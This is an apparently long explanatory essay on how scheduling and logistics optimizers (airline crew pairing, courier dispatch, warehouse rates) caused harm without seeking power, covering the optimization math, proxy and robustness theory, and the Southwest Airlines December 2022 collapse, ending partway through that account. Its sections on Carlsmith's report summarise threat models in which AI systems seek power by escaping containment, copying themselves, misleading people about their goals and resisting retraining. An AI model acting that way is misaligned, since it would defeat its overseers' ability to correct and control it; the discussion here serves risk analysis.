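# Harms from scheduling and logistics optimizers that sought no power

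## How scheduling optimizers work and whether they count as agents

A scheduling or logistics optimizer is a program that searches possible schedules, routes or work assignments for the one that scores best on a stated measure, within stated rules. Airlines use optimizers to assign crews to sequences of flights, parcel carriers to order the stops on a van's round, delivery apps to match couriers with orders, and shops to fill shifts. The methods come from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run large operations efficiently. In *Aircraft routing and crew pairing*, Parmentier and Meunier (2017) write that the field and the airlines have worked together successfully for at least five decades.

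Some scheduling optimizers have contributed to serious harm, including to stranded passengers and injured warehouse workers. Much of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns systems that would make their own plans, understand their position in the world, and try to gain power or keep people from switching them off. Scheduling software did harm without seeking power. It may belong to another subject, alongside faulty brakes and badly built bridges, or the usual picture of dangerous AI may be too narrow. Deciding between these views requires some detail about what the software computes. Airline crew scheduling is a good example because the problem is old, expensive and well documented.

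### Crew pairing

An airline's timetable consists of flight legs, each a single flight with fixed airports and times. Crews have to return home, and laws and union agreements limit their hours, so planners combine legs into pairings, which are sequences that begin and end at a crew's home base and that one crew can legally work. At Air France, a pairing can span up to four days. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on writing solution methods for such problems, lists the costs an airline tries to hold down: wages, hotel rooms, and "deadhead" travel, in which crew members ride as passengers to reach their next flight.

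The objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize, in this case total crew cost. A constraint is a condition every plan must meet, such as a legal limit on duty hours. The model is the simplified mathematical description of the operation, including its legs, pairings, costs and rules. The solver is the algorithm that searches the model for the best plan.

Parmentier and Meunier, who worked on the problem with Air France, use a standard formula whose core looks like this:

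$$\min \sum_{p \in P} c_p\, y_p \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{p \ni \ell} y_p = 1 \ \text{ for every leg } \ell, \qquad y_p \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $P$ is the set of all legal pairings, $c_p$ is the cost of pairing $p$, and $y_p$ is 1 if the plan uses that pairing and 0 otherwise. The left-hand expression adds up the cost of the chosen pairings. The condition beside it requires each leg to appear in exactly one chosen pairing, so every flight has exactly one crew. Mathematicians call this set partitioning because the chosen pairings divide the timetable into groups that don't overlap.

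In a small example, four flights, A to D, each need exactly one crew, and there are four legal pairings: AB at a cost of 5, CD at 5, AC at 4 and BD at 7. If AB covers flight A, then B already has a crew, which rules out BD, so CD must cover the other two flights. If AC covers A, then C already has a crew, which rules out CD, so BD must cover the other two. The only possible plans are therefore AB with CD, which costs 10, and AC with BD, which costs 11. A planner who started with AC because it is the cheapest single pairing would pay more overall, because the two remaining flights are expensive to staff together.

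Optimizers are useful mainly because how good one pairing is depends on what it leaves for the others, and people are bad at keeping track of this when there are many pairings. Major airlines face problems with several thousand flight legs, according to Parmentier and Meunier, and *HeuriGym* describes commercial products from Jeppesen and Sabre that process monthly schedules with tens of thousands of flights.

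At that size, nobody can list all the legal pairings. Solvers get around this with column generation, which starts from a small pool of pairings and adds others only when they might lower the total cost. Suppose the pool in the toy case holds just AC and BD, for a total of 11. The solver divides that total among the flights as prices, say 2 each for A and C and 3.5 each for B and D, so that the prices in each pairing add up to its cost. It then looks outside the pool for a pairing that costs less than the combined prices of its flights. AB costs 5 and its flights' prices add up to 5.5, so the solver adds it. AB doesn't lower the total on its own, because nothing in the pool can cover C and D without overlapping it. But the prices of A and B can now add up to no more than 5. Since all four prices still total 11, those of C and D must add up to at least 6. CD costs only 5, so the solver adds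 it too, and using AB and CD brings the total down to 10.

The real search continues this way until no outside pairing passes the price test. The prices come from a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractions of a pairing, so Parmentier and Meunier add a final step. They find a workable whole-number plan, add every remaining pairing that could belong to a better one, and solve again. The result is provably the cheapest plan, and they report reaching it within minutes on any problem Air France met in practice.

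### What "cheapest" leaves out

A provably cheapest plan is cheapest only according to the model. Air France's collective agreements run to hundreds of pages, and the model handles most of them by leaving illegal pairings out of $P$. Two further rules cap the share of pairings in the whole plan that span more than three days and the share of duties (a duty is one day's flying within a pairing) that contain more than three legs. The cost $c_p$ covers only wages and hotel nights, so the formula doesn't distinguish between two legal pairings that cost the same, even if one is much more tiring.

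An interest's effect on the plan therefore depends heavily on where it appears in the model. If a rest rule is a constraint, every plan must satisfy it, however much breaking it would save. If rest is instead a penalty in the objective, a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh it. If the modellers leave it out of both, the plan will protect rest only by chance.

In the 2017 work, Air France's aircraft routing (the companion problem of linking flight legs into routes for planes) ignored delay. Any set of routes was acceptable if it covered the flights with the available planes and brought each plane in for maintenance on time. *Managing delay in tail assignment* (2026) deals with the related Air France problem of deciding which individual aircraft flies which route. It keeps the set-partitioning form but adds to each route's operating cost an expected cost of delay, estimated by averaging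 over sampled scenarios. In the toy case, if AB involves a tight connection and the airline adds 2 to its cost for expected delay, AB with CD now costs 12, and AC with BD wins at 11. The plan changes because the cost formula changed, while the solver stays the same. A formula that leaves out delay assigns no value to slack, meaning spare time, staff or vehicles that a plan doesn't need on a normal day.

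A single model may also cover only part of the operation. Airlines have usually built aircraft routes first and crew pairings afterwards, but each plan affects the other because a crew that changes planes needs time to cross the airport. Optimizing the two separately may therefore not produce the best overall plan. Parmentier and Meunier cite a finding by Cordeau and colleagues that solving both problems together cuts costs by 5% on average, and a figure of 1.6% from Papadakos.

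The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Objectives are internal to the system and can be explicit, such as optimizing a cost function. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context. An airline's scheduling optimizer may have the objective of minimizing wages and hotel nights, but its cost function has no term for the purpose of running an airline that gets people where they are going.

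### Vans, couriers, shifts and warehouse rates

Vehicle routing is nearly the same problem, with delivery stops in place of legs and van rounds in place of pairings. Each stop must belong to exactly one round. *A Unified Column Generation and Elimination Method* (2025), a paper on solving very large set-partitioning problems, cites earlier work that used this formulation for vehicle routing and for deciding where to put facilities.

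Courier dispatch resembles vehicle routing, except that orders keep arriving, so the software repeatedly solves small problems with updated courier locations instead of one big monthly problem. Shift planning usually starts with a forecast of how many customers will come in each part of the day. The rule that every flight needs exactly one crew is replaced by a looser rule that every hour needs at least a certain number of staff. The planner may allow the schedule to fall short of that number at a penalty. The size of the penalty determines how often the shop is short-staffed, so choosing it is a management decision, even though it looks like a technical parameter.

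A warehouse may well use an optimizer to decide which worker collects which items and in what order, which is a small routing problem. But the work rate, the number of items a worker must handle per hour, need not come from any search. A manager can pick a number, or use the rate that the faster workers managed last month. Tracking software then compares each worker with the target and flags those who fall behind. Workers may reasonably call this "the algorithm", and it is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, rate, pay or dismiss workers, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't generate and score candidate plans. When such a rate injures people, the number a person chose is a more likely cause than anything a program computed, and the injury evidence should be read with that in mind.

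### Carlsmith's definitions

Whether any of this software counts as an agent depends on how the term is defined. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives an influential set of definitions. It sets out step by step the argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. His standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller has a model that connects actions with outcomes, and picks the actions whose outcomes rate highly. Whatever its internal machinery, a system counts if it works closely enough to this pattern for an observer to predict its behaviour on that basis. It still counts if it has objectives only while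 working on a task somebody has given it, or if it consists of many parts, none of which is a planner alone.

A planner has strategic awareness if the models it uses are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests that such a system could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off.

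Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help with one's objectives. Carlsmith is concerned with power-seeking that designers didn't intend and that stems from a fault in the system's objectives. His examples include breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies, misleading people about one's goals and resisting retraining.

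Carlsmith joins these ideas because the argument for catastrophe needs them together. Power is useful for almost any objective, but to recognize and act on that fact, a system must be able to plan and must model more of the world than, say, a game board. He expects a system with both abilities and a faulty objective to seek power by default in at least some circumstances, a hypothesis he calls instrumental convergence. He adds that the system should outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, because otherwise its attempts to gain power would achieve little. He treats the hypothesis as empirical and possibly false, and names this part of the argument as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

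In one of Carlsmith's examples, which resembles a logistics problem, an AI system runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply towns A and B, but a fault in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. Carlsmith grants that this may be quite harmful but considers it much less dangerous than power-seeking, because people can more easily limit and correct such harm. The record of real scheduling failures is a good way to test that claim.

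### Is a solver an agentic planner?

Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as an agentic planner. He also counts MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans with it, and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. He doesn't count thermostats, bottle caps or forest fires. He leaves some cases open, including AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar plays over long time spans, but it isn't clear how far it represents the long-term results of its moves.

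Two of his criteria have conflicting implications for scheduling software. He excludes a system that merely generates plans, such as a language model that completes the description of an excellent business plan, unless it generates them in order to select outputs that promote its objectives. But he also says that an agentic planner needs no particular set of opportunities to act, and that a system that can only answer questions may qualify.

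A crew-pairing solver has an objective, which is more explicit than those of most things people call agents because a person wrote it into the program. It also has a limited model of the world. It plans by searching for and scoring candidates, and Carlsmith mentions algorithms of exactly this type as explicit versions of the pattern he has in mind. But it doesn't obviously carry out its plans, since it returns a list of pairings that schedulers publish and crews fly.

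A solver is a poor match for the business-plan writer, despite this apparent similarity. In a later essay on the conditions under which AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith explains that the language model doesn't choose its text by predicting the consequences and comparing them with those of alternatives. A solver comes close to doing this, since it picks AB with CD over AC with BD based on a prediction of what each would cost.

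But the model predicts only what happens if crews fly the pairings. It has no variable for whether a scheduler will accept, edit or discard the solver's list. AlphaGo's model, by contrast, includes the opponent's replies to AlphaGo's moves. In that respect, the solver plans the airline's actions rather than its own, which counts against calling it an agent.

The fact that people carry out an optimizer's plans is only weak evidence against calling it an agent. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, a person placed its stones, but AlphaGo was no less of a planner because the person reliably put them where the program's output specified. Similarly, a solver whose pairings always go straight into the roster is closer to executing its plans than one whose pairings serve as a first draft.

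Demski's *Selection vs Control* helps explain why scheduling optimizers are hard to classify. It divides optimization into two kinds. In selection, an algorithm generates and scores candidates one after another, then outputs a single choice, and only that output matters. In control, a system takes one path through the world, and each decision changes what it can do afterwards, as with a heat-seeking missile. Chess programs do both, since they search among moves inside a model to play one actual game well. Demski admits that the two kinds are more like clusters than formally defined categories, but the monthly crew-pairing run is a nearly pure example of selection. In courier dispatch, each assignment moves a courier across town and so changes the next problem, which the software also solves. Dispatch is therefore selection running inside a control process, which makes it much more like a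 chess program, or AlphaGo, than crew pairing is.

Optimizers, then, are borderline agentic planners, some closer to the border than others. Strategic awareness doesn't raise the same difficulty. Carlsmith finds that AlphaGo lacks it because its models cover only the Go board. He thinks self-driving cars lack it too, because they plan with a sparse map of the route and short-term predictions of traffic, though he says he hasn't investigated this closely. A crew-pairing model is narrower still. Every option open to the solver is a combination of pairings, and every pairing is a sequence of flights. None of the $y_p$ stands for acquiring more servers or locking the schedulers out of the system. Carlsmith's later essay adds a separate condition for the central kind of power-seeking, which is that the system's search must include a plan to seek power. The form of the crew-pairing problem guarantees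 that the solver's search doesn't include one. A faster solver would find low-cost pairings sooner, but it would still be searching the same set of options.

So "non-agentic planner" is a contested label for such software. It is fair if an agent must act on the world and take account of its own actions in planning. It is hard to defend for an automatic dispatch system if AlphaGo and self-driving cars count as agents. Some of the disagreement may come from asking a yes-or-no question about a matter of degree. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* argues that agency and power-seeking both lie on a spectrum, and Carlsmith also allows that a system can be more or less similar to his human examples.

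EU law is similarly unclear about whether a scheduling optimizer is an AI system. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a program an AI system. A few paragraphs later, they exclude systems used to improve mathematical optimization, or to speed up and approximate well-established optimization methods. A company with a crew-pairing solver could find support in either passage, and the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

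Whether scheduling optimizers count as agentic planners affects what can be concluded from any serious harm they did. If they do not count, that harm fell outside any danger criterion (a rule for deciding which AI systems deserve special concern) that requires agentic planning. If they do, the harm is evidence that agentic planning can be dangerous without strategic awareness. The narrower description, that these systems lacked strategic awareness and did not seek power, is the well-founded one.

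### Who stands between the output and the world

The most useful distinction in practice is whether an optimizer recommends an action or carries it out, which has little to do with the mathematics. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised AI-risk researchers for neglecting this difference between a tool and an agent. He describes both as first calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then presents the result to a person in an easily understood form, while an agent executes it. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to change the settings or ignore the advice.

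On this account, the same solver may or may not count as an agent, depending on what its owner connects it to. A crew planner who receives proposed pairings weeks before the flights can reject some, add a rule and run the program again. A courier receives an assignment on a phone, typically without anyone at the company having looked at it. The calculation may be equally sophisticated in both cases, but the planner can stop a bad result before it does harm. A bad courier assignment may do harm before anyone corrects it, if anyone does.

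Human review can also fail to constrain an optimizer. Karnofsky imagined a tool that would show its likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. A list of several hundred pairings with a total at the bottom shows neither. In the toy case, the losing plan's total was only 1 higher than the winner's, and a planner with a good practical reason to avoid AB would want to know that avoiding it would add so little. If the program returns only the winner and the deadline is an hour away, approval is close to a formality. Carlsmith similarly says that when a system hands some of its sub-tasks to people, it may make no difference whether a human or a machine performs them if the human's part doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does. He also expects pressure towards fuller automation as people become the slow part of a fast process. To assess the review of any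 given optimizer, one therefore needs to know whether somebody had the time and the authority to change its output before it took effect.

The airline as a whole, with its software and its managers, is a planner with plenty of strategic awareness. But Carlsmith deliberately counts corporations as human agents, and this seems the right choice for the question of what the software contributed. If a company uses an optimizer to gain market power or to weaken its workers' position, the company is the one seeking power.

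A solver has no means of resisting correction, so any harm it does must take other forms, such as brittleness, harmful proxies and opacity. A brittle plan or system tends to work well under expected conditions and fail badly outside them. A harmful proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about and does damage when a system optimizes for it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a health-screening program that used predicted spending on patients as a proxy for how sick they were. Because less is spent on Black patients, the program rated them as less sick than they were. A system is opaque when affected people, managers or courts cannot find out why it produced a particular decision.

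## Theories of why optimized plans break and why proxies do harm

Slack in a schedule costs money even on days when nothing goes wrong, so a plan that minimizes cost without counting delays has little of it. At Air France, planes of the same type burn different amounts of fuel, and the cheapest plan keeps the most economical ones in the air as much as possible. *Managing delay in tail assignment* points out that this leads to short turn times (the time a plane spends on the ground between flights), so one late flight can delay every later flight on the plane's route.

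Some of this trimming is sensible, since an airline with a spare crew for every flight would go bankrupt. How much is sensible depends on how much harm failures do and whether they tend to happen at the same time.

### Reserve crews and correlated failure

Suppose an airline has ten duties a day and ten crews, and each crew has a 0.05 chance of being absent, independently of the others. The chance that all ten turn up is $0.95^{10}$, so with no reserve crew the airline covers all its duties on 60% of days. One reserve crew that always turns up can fill in for any single absence, which raises the figure to 91%. Two reserves raise it to 99%.

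The second reserve crew costs as much as the first but saves only about 31 duties a year, compared with about 147 for the first. The first is worth paying for if a lost duty costs more than about 2.5 times a crew's daily cost, and the second only if a lost duty costs more than about 12 times that daily cost. An airline that keeps one reserve crew, or none, may therefore have calculated correctly.

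Now suppose that a storm keeps all ten crews away on one day in twenty, and that everyone turns up on the other nineteen. Each crew is still absent 5% of the time, but reserves do much less good:

| Reserve crews | Days fully covered, independent absences | Duties lost per year, independent absences | Days fully covered, storm | Duties lost per year, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 183 | 95% | 183 |
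| 1 | 91% | 36 | 95% | 164 |
| 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% | 146 |

This is correlated failure, in which several parts of a system fail together because they share a cause. One or two reserves are no longer enough on the bad day, because they still leave nine or eight duties uncovered. A model that contains only the average absence rate treats the two situations as identical. Experience may not help much either, because in the storm case an airline with no reserves covers every duty on nineteen days out of twenty. A manager who looked at a typical fortnight would conclude that reserves were a waste.

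Covering the storm day in full would take ten reserve crews, who would be idle the rest of the time. The airline would probably do better to base its crews where one storm can't reach them all, or to get good at disruption recovery, which means repairing a schedule that events have made impossible to follow.

### What robustness costs

Robust optimization looks for plans that remain workable when some of the model's numbers turn out worse than expected. The crudest version assumes that every uncertain number takes its worst value at once, which makes for very expensive plans. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the planner choose how much protection to buy. In a constraint $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$, suppose each coefficient $a_j$ could turn out to be as much as $\hat a_j$ higher than expected. The planner picks a number $\Gamma$ and requires

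$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \max_{|S| \le \Gamma} \sum_{j \in S} \hat a_j |x_j| \le b$$

When $\Gamma$ is a whole number, the added term equals the greatest combined damage that errors in any $\Gamma$ coefficients could cause. Suppose a plane must fly ten legs before a scheduled maintenance slot, and each leg could overrun by up to 20 minutes. Protecting against overruns on all ten legs takes 200 spare minutes, while protecting against overruns on any two takes 40. If each leg independently has a 5% chance of overrunning, 40 minutes is enough about 99% of the time, by the same calculation as for the two reserve crews.

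Bertsimas and Sim's robust optimization method guarantees that a plan will work if no more than $\Gamma$ coefficients differ from their expected values. They also bound the probability of failure when more do, but that bound assumes that the coefficients vary independently. A storm violates this assumption because it delays many legs of a route at once. If a ten-leg route has 40 minutes of slack, a storm that delays every leg by 20 minutes uses up the slack after two legs.

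Airlines often use the simpler method of adding a fixed buffer to the minimum turn time. *Managing delay in tail assignment* finds that this buffer rules out some cheaper plans and often leaves no way to operate every flight with the available fleet, which an airline can't accept. The paper's alternative penalizes expected delay instead of lengthening every connection. Because it averages over whole scenarios, it can also account for delays that tend to happen together, though it covers storms only if the scenarios include them.

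### The optimizer's curse

Errors in the model's numbers cause a further problem, because optimization tends to select plans that the errors make look better than they are. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first.

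If three options are all worth zero and each is estimated with a random error whose standard deviation is one, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. With thirty such options, it would be about 2. Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average of 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported, when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At that separation, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

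Schedulers compare far more than thirty options, but the curse only affects estimated quantities. An airline knows its wages and hotel rates fairly well, but expected delays, driving times and customer forecasts are much less certain. A van route built from roads that looked quick in the data will probably take longer than planned, because some of those roads looked quick by luck.

The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is to shrink each estimate towards the typical value, and to shrink less reliable estimates more. Suppose that savings from rearranging a schedule vary around zero with a variance of 1. Plan X has an estimated saving of 3 with an error variance of 4, and plan Y has an estimated saving of 2 with an error variance of 1. If everything is normally distributed, Bayes' rule divides each estimate by one plus its error variance, which gives 0.6 for X and 1 for Y, so Y is the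 better choice despite its lower original estimate. If both estimates were equally reliable, shrinking would leave the ranking unchanged, and the curse would cause disappointment but not a worse decision.

### How delays spread

When a plan fails at one point, the problem often spreads. Chauhan, Ledwoch and colleagues (2023), in *Network science approach for identifying disruptive elements of an airline*, cite estimates that knock-on delays made up 30% to 60% of delays at European airports in 2017, and about 34% in the United States in 2007. They modelled one airline's flights as a network and found that a delay could reach any part of the network through a chain of four flights. Connections made by passengers changing planes were the most disruptive type.

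*Systemic delay propagation in the US airport network* (Fleurquin, Ramasco and Eguiluz, 2013) simulates American flights minute by minute, using records of 6.45 million flights from 2010. In the model, each plane follows its schedule for the day and can't make up time in the air. Planes are delayed when they arrive faster than an airport can handle them, and a flight may have to wait for passengers or crew from another plane. The researchers switched these mechanisms on and off and found that connecting passengers and crews spread congestion most. They also found that a little extra airport capacity hardly helped.

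The researchers also found evidence that a schedule itself can be fragile. March 12 had the second-worst average delay of the year, though they knew of no major outside event that day. When they imposed the same artificial delays on the schedules for March 12 and for a quiet day in April, large clusters of congested airports formed more easily on the March schedule. However, with its connection setting fixed in advance, the model predicted with only 66% accuracy whether a day would produce a large cluster.

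They reassigned the real delays from March 12 to random flights, and congestion got worse because the scattered delays hit more airports, including small ones with less capacity to recover. So although bunched failures are bad for a shared pool of reserve crews, they may be easier to contain within a network.

The model also treats each day separately, so it can't describe a disruption that lasts a week. Chauhan and colleagues mention a case in which bad weather affected 2,565 flights and delays kept spreading for more than 12 days.

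*A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters* (Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan, 2025) claims that air networks optimized for efficiency naturally drift into a state where a small disturbance can set off a collapse of any size. Self-organized criticality comes from a model of a sandpile. Grains fall one at a time until the slope is so steep that the next grain may move a few others or start an avalanche. Avalanche sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of an event of size $s$ is proportional to $s^{-\alpha}$ and no size is typical. The paper fits a power law with an exponent of 2.4 to the number of US airports disrupted at once. At that exponent, an event twice as large is about five times as rare, so very large events are uncommon but not extremely rare.

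In a simulation of airport networks, airports accumulate stress at random. When an airport's stress reaches a threshold, the airport fails and passes a share of that stress to its neighbours, which may then fail too. When the share is 0.5, no cascade involves more than 16 airports. When it is 0.99, the risk of a system-wide cascade is 37.1% in a hub-and-spoke network, where most traffic passes through a few large airports, and 61.6% in a point-to-point network, where flights link many airports directly. The researchers call this an efficiency–resilience paradox, in which changes that improve everyday performance make the network worse at absorbing shocks.

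The simulation doesn't establish that paradox, because it contains no timetable, crews or cost function. Salvaña and colleagues treat a high share of redistributed stress as efficiency, but they don't measure that share at any airline or show that optimizing a schedule raises it. The power law is also open to question. Fleurquin and colleagues found that the size of the largest congested cluster in 2010 appeared to follow an exponential distribution, which implies a typical size and makes giant clusters much rarer than a power law would. The two studies measured different things over different periods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they give different impressions of how normal a huge failure is.

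Some of the 2025 paper's outputs are plainly wrong. It reports frequent disruptions to a billion passengers, but it assumes 80,000 passengers per airport, so a single such disruption would have to involve 12,500 airports. The paper is more useful for understanding how cascades could happen than for estimating how likely they are. It cites the 2022 Southwest disruption as an example, but a statistical reconstruction of that event is better evidence.

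### Paying for the measurable task

In these theories, harm arises when events depart from the plan, but a proxy can also do harm when everything goes to plan. Economists worked out one reason for this long before warehouses had tracking software.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. They argue that incentive pay affects which tasks workers focus on as well as how hard they work. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may produce more at the expense of quality, or neglect the machines they share. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly argue that it leads teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

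Suppose a worker divides effort between quantity, which the employer measures perfectly, and quality, which it measures badly. If an hour of either is equally tiring, the worker will put all the effort into whichever pays better. An employer that needs both must therefore pay the same rate for each. But a high rate for badly measured quality makes wages depend partly on luck, and workers who dislike risk will want extra pay to accept that. Both rates should therefore be low. If the employer can't measure quality at all, both should be zero and the best contract is a fixed wage, provided people will do some work without a bonus.

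This result is directly relevant to algorithmic management, where tracking software can measure one part of a job almost perfectly. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom (2018) warns that a measure's accuracy isn't sufficient reason to reward people for what it measures, and is sometimes a reason not to. His examples include daily sales targets at the American bank Wells Fargo, under which some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The bank made an estimated $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties.

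An employer can encourage careful work without measuring it better. It can weaken the reward for speed, so that workers give up less by taking care. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

The theory explains injuries to workers less well than it explains poor quality. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the strain of the job is part of the worker's cost of effort, and the worker can turn the contract down, so the employer has to pay enough to make up for the strain. Uncompensated injuries from the work rate therefore need further explanation. For instance, workers may not foresee the injuries, or may have no better job to go to.

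### What happens to whatever the objective omits

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who write contracts, since both have trouble putting everything they intend into terms that will guide behaviour. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled what can happen when a system's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Resources in the model are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

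Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest allowed value. Otherwise, the system could give up a little more of that attribute and improve its score. If an airline's objective ignores rest and the law requires ten hours, the theorem predicts that crews will get exactly ten hours wherever a shorter rest would save money. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between pairings that cost the same, because reducing rest there wouldn't improve the score.

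Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reaching the floor isn't necessarily a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which people end up below any chosen level of well-being. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Legal limits on working hours matter in this theory because they raise the floor.

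A warehouse work rate shows how a proxy can be useful at first and harmful later. Suppose that output at a rate of $r$ items per hour is worth $r$, and that it causes harm worth $r^2/400$ which nobody includes in the objective. The net benefit is

$$r - \frac{r^2}{400}$$

The net benefit peaks at 100 when the rate $r$ is 200. At a rate of 300, output is worth 300 and the harm is 225, so the net benefit falls to 75. At 400, the harm cancels the value of the output, but the proxy, which measures only output, is still rising.

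Making the employer pay for part of the harm may not be enough. If it pays a share $k$, the best rate for the employer is $200/k$. An employer that pays two-thirds of the harm still chooses 300, and one that pays half chooses 400, where the net benefit is zero. A cap of 200 would produce the best result even if the employer paid nothing, but whoever set the cap would need to know roughly where the net benefit peaked.

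Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that a similar peak can exist for much more capable systems. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system achieves them. A limited amount of optimization for an imperfect proxy can do better than none, which they call Goldilocks' law. But under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system will produce catastrophically bad outcomes unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The designer would have to identify safe outcomes, and fallbacks for any that proved unattainable.

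Those conditions don't describe crew pairing well, where the solver can only choose among legal sequences of flights. Marklund and colleagues also observe that most known cases of systems exploiting flawed objectives have been benign, and that designers can usually fix a particular flaw once they find it. On this theory, the harm from scheduling software should be limited and correctable, much like the harm Carlsmith expected from his faulty electrical grid.

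Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep benefiting from an incomplete objective if they regularly revise it to include whatever currently matters most. Their guarantee assumes that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions. An airline that plans crews monthly can revise its objective before each run, but a courier dispatch system may make a great many assignments before anyone reviews its formula.

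These theories can't show how often such harm occurs or how severe it is. If the harm in the warehouse example were $r^2/4000$, the peak would be at 2,000 items an hour, probably faster than anyone could work, and maximizing output would be fairly harmless. Only injury records can show which case is closer to a real warehouse. The equations also can't be used to assign responsibility, since $r$ has the same effect whether a program computed it or a manager picked it, and the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model rewards the wrong thing without any software.

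## The Southwest Airlines collapse of December 2022

At Christmas 2022, Winter Storm Elliott shut down the two biggest stations of Southwest Airlines, one of the largest American carriers, at the same time. Southwest then lost track of many of its crews and kept cancelling flights for days after other airlines had recovered. The disruption affected more than two million passengers, according to the Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023), which settled the federal consumer-protection case against the airline.

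The most detailed accounts come from two witnesses at a Senate hearing on 9 February 2023. Andrew Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, and Captain Casey Murray (2023), who led the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association, each gave testimony titled *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. Southwest had a motive to stress the weather, because the Department of Transportation was investigating whether it had sold a schedule it couldn't realistically fly. The union had a motive to stress bad management, because it bargains over pilots' pay and conditions and a Southwest vice president had blamed the trouble partly on pilots calling in sick. The accounts are probably reliable where they agree.

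### Warnings before the storm

According to Murray, the union had warned Southwest since 2014 that its crew-scheduling technology and procedures were failing. In June 2021 the union told managers that the network had no margin for error. The airline had added 18 cities in 16 months during the pandemic, and passengers were coming back. That October, thunderstorms in Florida left Southwest unable to manage its crews, and it cancelled more than 2,200 flights over a holiday weekend, which cost it $75 million.

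In a podcast on 7 November 2022, Murray said he feared that one more thunderstorm or router failure would cause a complete meltdown, perhaps at Thanksgiving or Christmas. The same month, Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, told reporters that the airline had outgrown its tools.

Murray's warning named no particular fault, and he counts a major breakdown at Southwest every 18 months since 2011, so such a warning was likely to come true eventually. The events of October 2021 are better evidence of a specific weakness at the airline, which lost control of its crews then without any ice or snow. But managers also had reason to feel reassured, because Watterson testified that Southwest completed 99.1% of its flights in the last quarter of 2022 before the storm, its best result in several years. As in the reserve-crew example, that figure gave little indication of how the airline would perform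 in a storm.

### From 20 to 30 December

On Tuesday 20 December, managers told the union that Chicago Midway might close completely and that Denver would lose some flights. They expected to have plenty of time to cancel flights in an orderly way. Murray says they had no extra crew schedulers on standby, offered overtime pay too late, and had too few covers to protect parked engines from ice.

Conditions in Denver worsened sharply on Wednesday night, with heavy snow, quarter-mile visibility and a temperature of −8°F (−22°C). From that evening until Friday morning, Southwest cancelled almost every flight at Denver, its largest station. It also cancelled almost every flight at Midway, its second largest, from midday on Thursday through Friday. Watterson lists several causes, including too little de-icing equipment and cold that affected the hydraulics of passenger bridges and the fuel in ground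 vehicles.

By Thursday morning, crew schedulers had rebuilt the day's assignments to allow for the delays and for crews who were running out of legal working hours. A wave of last-minute cancellations then forced them to start again. On Friday, by Murray's account, the airline's software produced an aircraft recovery plan that didn't match the available crews. Managers were also calling on reserve pilots before pilots who had volunteered for overtime, because reserves were cheaper. They reversed this policy later, after most of the damage was done.

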